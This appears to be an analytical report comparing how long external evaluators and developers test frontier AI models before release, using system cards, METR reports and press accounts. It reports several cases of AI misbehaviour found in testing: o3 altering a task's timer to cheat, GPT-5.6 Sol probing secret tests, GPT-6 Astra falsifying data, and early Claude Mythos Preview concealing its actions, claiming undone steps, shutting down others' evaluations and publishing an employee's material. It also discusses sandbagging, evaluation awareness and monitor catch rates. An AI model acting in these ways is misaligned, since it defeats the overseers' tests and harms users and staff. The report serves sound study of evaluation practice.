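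METR's testing time for OpenAI models rose until GPT-5 and then fell by half. UK AISI's testing time for Anthropic models rose slightly and then fell sharply. These patterns are consistent with what some testers told Axios, that they now get days instead of weeks, but they are equally consistent with testing windows that vary from launch to launch. METR's 2026 windows would be the most useful evidence here. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models OpenAI previewed in June 2026, but OpenAI's summary of that work contains no dates.

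A shorter window may reflect a smaller update rather than a less generous developer. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and could build on the risk assessment it had written three months earlier. Eleven days may therefore have been as adequate for this update as 23 days for a new generation.

That excuse doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Apollo got three days to test it, the shortest calendar period in the table. Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage, not hacking skill, but a model's intentions matter more when it can break into well-protected systems without help. If developers matched testing time to the size of the advance in capability, this period should have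 been among the longest.

### Evaluations with no published duration

Most evaluations have no published duration. OpenAI's cards illustrate this well because they name the outside testers and usually report their results in some detail. The next table adds the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) to the three OpenAI cards already mentioned. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that measures hacking ability. OpenAI reported no results for the two government institutes in the first row, only that it had given them early access for testing.

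| Model | Release | Evaluators for which OpenAI gave no testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, the US and UK government institutes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Apollo Research, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 (preview) | Apollo Research, Irregular, METR, SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Irregular, SecureBio, UK AISI |

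OpenAI gave the testing time for three of the 18 evaluations. For the other 15, the closest thing to a duration is UK AISI's comment that it had only "a limited amount of testing time" to study how well overseers could monitor GPT-6 Astra.

METR's record is better. It lists ten reports up to November 2025 on evaluations it did in partnership with developers, and miclchen has a METR duration for six of them. The other four cover GPT-4 and the first Claude; GPT-4o; the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. METR's three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models involved no company, so there was no access window to disclose.

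The sample is skewed toward METR, which supplies nearly half of the known durations, largely because it writes its own reports and tends to describe its access in them. For other evaluators, public information usually depends on what the developer includes in the system card.

The gaps could bias the median in either direction. Evaluators have a reason to mention the testing time when it was too short, since it explains the limits of their results, and this would over-represent short windows. METR, for example, noted that it had "only three weeks", and Apollo gave its limited window as one reason to draw little from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. But developers have a reason not to disclose an embarrassingly short window.

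Irregular's and SecureBio's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra are undated, but some details of their scale are available. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. SecureBio tested four configurations of Astra, two of them with safeguards, using question sets, agent tasks and manual probing. It had tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. SecureBio may have had more time with Astra, or it may have had more staff or better automation, so the number of days can't be worked out from the amount of work.

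For some models, it is unclear when the testing window ends. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to continue testing before making it generally available. An evaluator who started a week before this preview and continued through it would have had one week of testing before release if the preview counts as the release, and several weeks if general availability does. As more companies launch in stages, counting only the time before the first release will make outside testing look shorter than it is, although anything found later comes too late for the first group of users.

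### Versions, access and volume behind the day counts

Evaluators spent many of the days in the table testing versions that the public never used. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI described Apollo's version of GPT-6 Astra as "near-final" and representative. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and UK AISI each had a representative launch checkpoint and one that refused fewer requests, so their results probably apply more directly to the released model than SecureBio's do. However, their evaluations are among those with no published duration.

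Few documents show how an evaluator divided its time between versions of a model. METR's report on its 11-day evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which covered more than one version, is more informative than most. METR gave the model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and ran each project five times. Three of those five runs used the early checkpoint that METR received first, and 11 of the 31 research-task transcripts in which METR could read the model's reasoning came from it too.

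The kind of access can also change within a testing window. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but could run large numbers of tests with the model's reasoning visible on only two. Access to the reasoning matters more than extra days for questions such as how often models write that they are being tested. Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 for that comparison because its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had not included the reasoning.

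The number of days is also a poor guide to the number of tests. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran the basic form of one simulated research task 10,000 times and found 17 runs in which the model falsified data. It then ran 20,000 control versions, which added an explanation of the harm false labels would do, and found no falsification. METR had almost four times as many days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the automated check for cheating covered 385 runs. Each of METR's runs could use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and some of the tasks would take a person many hours.

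The 3/*n* rule for clean runs gives an upper limit of 0.015% for Apollo's 20,000 control runs. For a clean set of 385 runs, the limit would be 0.8%, about fifty times higher. Apollo's limit applies only to that task and wording, and it holds only if the model wasn't behaving well because it suspected a test. METR's slower runs can show whether a model can carry through a long project, which short runs can't show, however many there are.

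Active testing time is public for almost none of these evaluations. The closest figure is UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which may include set-up. CAISI spent two to three days or more of its week with Claude Opus 4.5 on attacks. If that was typical, the median window of five weekdays includes perhaps half a week of attacks, plus any other testing the evaluator had time for.

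## Evidence on how long developers test their own models

Developers seldom publish the date they start testing their own models, but the date an outside evaluator receives a model gives a minimum for how long the developer had it before release. For example, METR received a checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release, so OpenAI's staff had some version of it for at least that long.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. Their one example is Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

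Six weeks of internal deployment means that six weeks passed between first internal use and release. During that time the developer keeps changing the model, and most of the staff who use it are doing their ordinary work rather than testing it. The in-house testing team may have the final checkpoint for only the last few days. Accounts of in-house testing that seem to conflict, with months in one and days in another, may be based on different measures.

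### OpenAI's testing from GPT-4 to o3

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long test. Testers had up to six months with it before its launch in March 2023, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. That roughly fits OpenAI's statement, quoted by miclchen, that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. A person familiar with the work said testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. A two-week test might well have missed them. But the published account doesn't identify the capabilities or explain why finding them took two months, and testers with more experience or better tools might have found them sooner.

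OpenAI seems to have rushed its final test of GPT-4o, despite having had versions of the model for a long time. Outside testers had snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, so OpenAI's staff had versions for at least that long. Windows Central, citing a 2024 press report, says the safety team had little time to test the model. OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party before the team began testing, and one source said the company planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to release.

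Both accounts of GPT-4o can be true. OpenAI said the snapshots came from different stages of training and safeguard development. Testers could learn a lot about the model's abilities from a March snapshot, but they could not check the finished safeguards until shortly before launch.

The best-known claim about in-house testing time came a year later. On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given both its staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'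 AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week.

One of the newspaper's sources, who knew the work on o3, said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The source blamed commercial demand, saying "they want it out faster."

The mention of staff matters because short testing windows for outsiders don't rule out much longer ones for in-house testers. If OpenAI's own testers also had only days, they had little more time than outsiders for that stage of the work.

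The complaints were also about which tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI had committed to test for misuse by further training versions of its models, for instance on biology, to see how dangerous someone could make them. This training requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in 2025, mentioned a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A team with only days for testing would probably drop slow, labour-intensive tests like these.

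OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of GPT-5, one that doesn't refuse requests, for some of its tests that summer. But removing refusals does not add the specialist knowledge that further training on biology might.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI said it had automated some tests, which reduced the time they needed. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required it to train the special versions, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. The reported replies do not include a different number of days.

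Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing for some tests. A computer can run thousands of short tasks overnight, and Apollo Research completed 30,000 runs of one simulated task in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. Automation saves less time on expert attacks, trials with human participants and reading transcripts to see why a model failed. If the special biology tests are typical, these are also the parts that people told the newspaper had become less thorough.

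According to The Decoder, a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test one version of a model and release another, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. If so, weeks of testing on a checkpoint count almost fully towards the released model. But that probably depends on what is being tested. Late training may barely change what a model knows about viruses but greatly change how often it ignores an instruction. Evidence from Anthropic, discussed below, suggests such a difference.

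### How much weight the anonymous accounts can bear

Eight sources are much stronger evidence than one, and any who still worked at OpenAI risked their jobs by talking. But we can't tell from the press summaries which of the eight were staff and which were outsiders, or which model and test each person was describing. The other outlets were repeating the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm the number of days.

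Even honest insiders may not know about all of a developer's testing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that "details about safety procedures were very siloed" and that it was hard to tell who was working on what. Someone who had four days for one test may not have known that a colleague had spent six weeks on another. People who complain to a newspaper are also likely to be unhappier than their colleagues, and nearly all testers would like more time.

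At least one tester, METR, had more than a few days with o3. Its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days by OpenAI's count. METR must have started by 2 April to finish by the release on 16 April, so it had been testing for more than a week when the story appeared. However, it was testing earlier checkpoints. "Days" therefore probably refers only to some groups of testers, or to the time testers had with late versions.

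This makes "from six months to days" a misleading comparison. The GPT-4 figure covers a whole testing programme on a model that was changing throughout, whereas the o3 figure may cover only the last stage of testing. OpenAI could also reuse tests from its o1 models on o3. The accounts are decent evidence that OpenAI's final tests had become rushed by 2025 and that employees felt this, but weak evidence about how long staff had been able to use o3.

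### METR's 60-day allowance

The head start inside OpenAI also matters for forecasts, and METR had to estimate it in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted an upper limit on the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months, so it estimated how fast that horizon had been growing and extended the trend from the new model's score. But the model's release date might be the wrong starting point, because if OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for a while, its best internal models would already be further along the trend.

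METR therefore moved the starting point back by 60 days. It then took the 97.5th percentile of its simulated forecasts, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

The allowance changes the forecast modestly. METR had earlier found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. At those rates, 60 days of extra progress lengthens the time horizon by 22% to 41%.

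The 60-day figure is an assumption METR made before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information, which METR says allowed "a more confident determination" and supported its final upper limit of 20 hours. METR did not publish the actual lag, and readers can't tell from the 20-hour limit whether the lag was longer or shorter than 60 days.

Even a confirmed lag of 60 days would not mean that OpenAI spent 60 days on safety testing. METR was allowing for any similarly capable model that OpenAI might have deployed internally, not only early versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff might have been using such a model to write code while the safety team worked on something else.

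METR's log is more informative about the final checkpoint. METR received it on 7 November, OpenAI named it as final on the 11th, and OpenAI released the model on the 19th. OpenAI therefore had the checkpoint for at least 12 days before release and had settled on it at least eight days before. Its staff may have had the checkpoint for some time before sending it to METR. If OpenAI sent it promptly, both sides had it for about the same time, even if staff had been using a comparable model since September.

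The 12 November notice of a possible bug in that checkpoint further shortened the useful testing time. In-house results from before the notice may have needed repeating, as METR's did, and only a week remained before release.

### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published unusually clear dates for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the card's date of 7 April. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not put it on general sale and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's explanation of that decision doesn't include when it was made or when the final checkpoint was ready.

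Anthropic previously let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as it seemed ready based on tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on Anthropic's systems. METR recommends checks at this stage, including tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

During those 24 hours, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests from staff and examined what it did. They tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it refused. They also saw it claim to have carried out steps it had not. They found no sign of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead.

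The worst behaviour appeared later, during internal deployment, when Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted an employee's internal technical material on a public website, against the employee's wishes.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed such behaviour. The incidents were rare and tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests could not imitate well. Only a small group had access to the model during the review, which limited the variety of tasks it was given. The reviewers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most obvious failures.

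This is strong evidence that in-house exposure is useful, even when nobody is formally testing. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cases of the model concealing what it had done in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, which implies that it screened more than a million. An external evaluator with a week of access could hardly match that volume of real work or have as many colleagues to notice problems.

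However, most of the evidence from the six weeks was about versions that the partners would never use. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed its training several times in response. Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved and found no clear cases of it covering its tracks. How reassuring that is depends on how much staff had used the final version. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million sessions without a case. If staff had the final version for only a few days, most of the million-plus sessions came from earlier versions.

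In-house teams also face the checkpoint problem in their slowest tests. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint for its expert attacks and its trials of how much the model helped people with biology, because these take longer than automated tests. It ran the automated tests on several checkpoints, and the scores suggested that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one. This supports OpenAI's defence of checkpoint testing for knowledge and skill. However, the model's conduct improved between early and final versions, which counts against extending that defence to behaviour.

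Anthropic also says that its assessment of the model's alignment, which looked for problems such as deception and hidden goals, took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". If that means 500 to 900 hours, it is equivalent to two to four people working full time for the six weeks. The figure excludes the biology and hacking tests, and the assessment ran throughout the later stages of training, which may have lasted longer than six weeks. A large part of the company used the model for weeks, but the dedicated alignment work would have needed only a few people.

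Even with weeks to test, Anthropic still faced some time pressure. It says that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

### Later Anthropic models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released on 9 June, relies even more on internal use. To judge whether the model could do the work of its researchers, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's experience in their daily work, where the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic's automated research tasks no longer helped much, because the model beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them. The company mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" but does not say there when that period began.

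This makes the in-house advantage larger for some questions. External evaluators can be given the same tests as employees, but they cannot easily reproduce months of ordinary work at an AI company. Evidence from daily use is also harder to check, because impressions are subjective, as Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card, and readers can't judge how much experience they are based on without knowing whether "extensive" means two weeks or ten.

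As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran most of its slower biology tests on an earlier helpful-only version. This time, though, it did not directly compare that version with the final model, but expected their relevant abilities to be broadly similar. It ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final model, along with an exercise that gave pairs of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. The final model must therefore have existed long enough before release for the teams to do this work and for independent experts to grade it, but Anthropic doesn't say how long in its account of these tests.

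Anthropic was apparently still correcting and rerunning one of its in-house tests in the last nine days before the model's release. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one. While evaluating the new model, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the measured speed. It repeated the test in June 2026 for ten models, with roughly 30 trials each, and published the system card on 9 June. The fault had affected every earlier run of the test, and having more time with each model had not been enough to reveal it. The corrected score for one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 59% higher than the original.

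Some models have no release date from which to measure testing time. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", alongside Mythos 5, for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Staff can use such a model indefinitely, but external evaluators who get access only ahead of a launch never get to test it.

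### Comparing both sides on the same model

For four models, there is at least some information on how long developers tested in-house. For each of these models, a figure for external testing time is either available for comparison or missing when there should be one.

| Model | In-house | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | At least ten weeks with some version; "little time" for the safety team's tests | About ten weeks before launch, for a whole programme of testers |
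| o3 | "Days" for some staff, by anonymous accounts | METR: 15 days or three weeks, on earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60 days with a similar model, assumed by METR; at least 12 days with the final checkpoint | METR: 15 days from first access to release, at most 12 with the final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 days of internal use | Several groups, including government bodies; no duration in Anthropic's summary of their work |

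None of these rows compares how long each side actively tested. The row for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest. If METR's assumption was right, OpenAI's staff had a comparable model for four times as long as METR had any version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the final checkpoint, the two periods could have been nearly equal, depending on how soon OpenAI gave it to METR. METR may have had o3 for longer than some of OpenAI's own testers did, though in older versions.

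The figures cover OpenAI only up to November 2025 and do not cover Google DeepMind, so they may not describe current practice at either company.

How much longer in-house teams test a model than external evaluators can depend on whether we count time with any version or only with the final one. Suppose an in-house team has a model for 60 days before launch and an external evaluator has it for eight, but both receive the final checkpoint eight days before launch. The in-house team has 7.5 times as long with the model overall, but both have the same amount of time with the version that the public will use.

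The fair figure usually lies between these two, because testing an older version is worth something. Let *w* be the value of a day spent on an earlier checkpoint, as a fraction of a day spent on the final one. The in-house team then has the equivalent of 8 + 52*w* days, against the evaluator's eight:

| Value of a day on an earlier checkpoint (*w*) | In-house equivalent, in days | Ratio to the evaluator's 8 days |
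|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 4.25 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 13.2 | 1.65 to 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 to 1 |

*w* may be close to 1 for questions about what a model knows, since Anthropic found similar biology scores across checkpoints of Mythos Preview. It may be much lower for questions about how a model behaves, because Anthropic kept retraining the model to remove the behaviour that staff had reported. The same 60 days can therefore give the in-house team a large advantage in testing biological knowledge but a small one in testing reckless behaviour.

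The example favors external evaluators by assuming that they receive the final checkpoint. METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. When external evaluators lack the final version, the in-house team does all the testing of it before release, even if it has only one day.

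## What external evaluators said short windows kept them from concluding

Only the evaluators know which tests they dropped and which questions were still open when a model launched, but several have described this in public. Their complaints include too little time, no access to a model's reasoning, reliance on developers' claims they could not check, and tests that have become too easy for the models. With more time, evaluators could sometimes have fixed one of the other problems.

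### METR's evaluations in early 2025

METR had about a week each to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 for the ability to act autonomously. The short window is the only limit that miclchen quotes METR as mentioning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is a reason to treat the results as preliminary, but it doesn't show what METR would have done with a second week.

METR also had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for its seven days of testing, so more time with that checkpoint would not have shown what later training changed. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that it had done "extensive safety evaluations" and found no significant increase in risk over existing models. METR's testing was too narrow to confirm or dispute such a broad claim.

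That April, METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, longer than those of any other public model and longer than METR had projected. It caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, but in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

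TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation effort. The time horizons are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. This makes it hard to base a safety conclusion on them, because that requires knowing the most a model can do.

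Other limits had little to do with time, and two more weeks of reading the model's outputs would not have helped the evaluators much. According to OpenAI's summary of the report, METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs to suggest sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability), but such behaviour might not show up in outputs at all. Detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning. Apollo Research, which found that o3 sometimes deceived its users, also suggested looking at the reasoning.

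The cheating result was more robust. If o3 tampers with the chip task in 5 of 24 attempts, an evaluator who runs it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. At the average rate of 1%, the evaluator would need around 300 attempts for a 95% chance. METR could catch this behaviour quickly because it had written a task that brought it out long before OpenAI sent it the model.

METR's description of this evaluation as "relatively short" is slightly odd, because even the lower of the two published figures, fifteen days, is more time than it had with o1-mini, o1-preview or GPT-4.5. METR may have been comparing it with its work on the full version of o1, for which no dates are published, or with the amount of work to be done.

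OpenAI's system card reported the 15 days and most of METR's findings, including the view that testing a fully trained model supports only "limited safety assurances". It mentioned that evaluators might need to account for "known elicitation gaps", but it did not repeat METR's expectation that o3 would score higher with more effort. Anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would therefore have missed the most direct consequence of the short window. OpenAI's decision did not depend on METR's score. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own tests and determined that neither model reached the High level in any of the three areas of risk OpenAI tracks. When the Financial Times asked about shorter testing that month, OpenAI mainly cited automation in its defence.

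### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

In the clearest admission of haste, Anthropic acknowledged, as quoted by miclchen, that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 at short notice and in a hurry. As the model's developer, Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate how rushed the testing was, whereas an evaluator might. In the quoted passage, however, Anthropic doesn't identify any question that the two evaluators had to leave open.

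Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in the two weeks before launch but declined to give any formal assessment of the model, and Anthropic launched it without one. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted by miclchen, Apollo would have needed to develop further experiments and expected that this "would have taken a significant amount of time".

That complaint is about time, but *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card on the forum LessWrong, says evaluation awareness had made the existing experiments inadequate. By its account, the model recognised so often that it was being tested that good behaviour in a test meant little.

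The critique presents the model's awareness of being tested as the whole explanation, while miclchen's extract mentions only time, but both seem to be needed. Apollo could have run its usual tests in the days it had, as its three days with GPT-6 Astra later showed, but it could not have invented, built and checked a new kind of test before the launch. The same window might have been enough if Apollo had already had tests that Opus 4.6 could not recognise. Spending three more weeks repeating the old tests would have produced more data but left the same doubt.

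Another complaint in the critique is that Anthropic buried the refusal as a "procedural footnote" when it should have been treated as an alarm. This has some merit, because a reader who sees Apollo, the outside group that specialises in scheming, named among the testers could easily assume that it gave a favourable verdict when it gave none. The refusal left the public with one fewer independent reason to believe that the model wasn't misaligned, though it isn't evidence of misalignment.

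Anthropic's staff had similar trouble with their own tests of the same model, even though they had more time with it. According to the critique, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental scaffold, on a task where the threshold was 100-fold and Anthropic associated 300-fold with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the formal tests no longer gave clear results on autonomy, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that releasing the model was the right decision but that the process behind it "is breaking down".

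The 427-fold result also shows why METR's remark about simple scaffolds matters. The most impressive score came from an experimental set-up, and an evaluator with a week rarely has time for the trial and error needed to find one.

### What testers told Axios in July 2026

Axios reported in July 2026 that testing time had dropped from weeks to days for some testers, and that testers often had to share one capped connection to a model. Such a cap can reduce how much testing fits into the same number of days. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. At 5 million tokens each, the 385 runs that METR checked for cheating would total about 1.9 billion tokens. If a connection carried a million tokens a minute, one evaluator with sole use of it would need 32 hours for those runs. Four evaluators sharing it equally would each need more than five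 days of continuous running for the same number of runs, with no allowance for mistakes or a new checkpoint.

The cap and the sharing are choices about access, and a developer could end both without delaying a launch. It would have to give up computing capacity, which is scarce just before a release, but developers usually keep windows short to avoid delay.

Axios did not name the testers, say how many there were or identify the models, so its report can't show how common these conditions are. METR fared better soon afterwards. It had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, and ten with Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, slightly more than the nine weekdays it had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier. Evaluators who are less well known, or who test for something the developer is less interested in, may well get less time.

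A longer window would not resolve the testers' other complaints. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models were cheating more and increasingly detecting when they were being evaluated. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking" because when every model scores 95% on a test, the companies may have trained on it. Cisco had built a new test for its own security models because it could not find a better way to measure them.

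### A low-risk conclusion after two weeks

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best example of a short evaluation that reached a firm conclusion. After about two weeks, METR judged the model low-risk and expected further development to remain low-risk for six months if it followed the same trend. METR did not complain about the length of the window.

A rough measurement was enough partly because the model was far below the level of concern. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. Under the most generous assumptions it could make, which counted cheating as success and left out faulty tasks, the estimate rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

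The other was help from OpenAI. METR based its assessment partly on the company's answers to its questions. OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results
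- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work

These assurances partly substituted for more testing time. An evaluator who worries that a better scaffold exists can spend weeks looking for it or ask the developer. Asking took five days and settled the matter only if OpenAI's answer was true and complete. METR wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and assumed they were true. The case therefore shows only that two weeks of outside testing can be enough for an evaluator who takes the developer's word on several points. Relying on the developer in this way is a mild form of the self-assessment that outside testing is meant to check.

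METR also narrowed its question and did not assess the model's alignment. It left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had covered for GPT-5. The limit there was access and information, since a convincing assessment might need "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer".

METR's check for sandbagging was also limited. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities. By the 3/*n* rule, 81 clean transcripts can't exclude a sandbagging rate of about 3.7%, even if the reviewers missed nothing. They probably would have missed some cases, because the automated monitor that read 51 of the transcripts had earlier caught only 79% of artificial examples. METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample. More time, or visible reasoning in all its main runs, would have helped.

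### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and a guide from OpenAI to setting up the scaffold. It still could not produce a time horizon it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

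METR scored these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, counting cheating as success raised the estimate by less than 40%. Leaving out the cheating attempts is the least informative choice, because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of that range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

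METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's information mattered more than it had in November because METR's own measurement had mostly failed.

METR attributed this failure to the tasks and the model's behaviour and did not mention a lack of time. More time might still have helped. METR noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so with several more weeks it could have closed the loopholes, rewritten the instructions and rerun the tasks. But it could do that work between evaluations, without access to an unreleased model, and a more capable model may find new loopholes.

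More testing time alone would not resolve one of METR's doubts. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would wonder whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

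### Anthropic's models in 2026

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that same month on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it still sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would require "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

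METR said that it would have to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Building and checking a task that would take a skilled person weeks is slow. Longer access to Mythos 5 would have helped only if METR already had such tasks or had time to finish them during the window.

METR changed its approach for the next models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. It supplemented this information with its own tests, run over ten business days with visible reasoning. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over another ten business days to study how far the model might speed up Anthropic's research. It did not try to judge the model's alignment or verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in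 its own policies.

There was plenty of time before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. For a broader view, it referred readers to a separate assessment based on "much more internal information".

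In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied publicly available models for METR, so no launch date limited their testing time. They still report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How far to trust these statements

The evaluators' reasons give some idea of what a longer window would have changed. The last column below is an inference from those reasons.

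| Model | What the evaluator could not settle | Would more days alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | How well it performs with better elicitation | Yes |
| o3 | Whether it hides its abilities | Hardly, without its reasoning |
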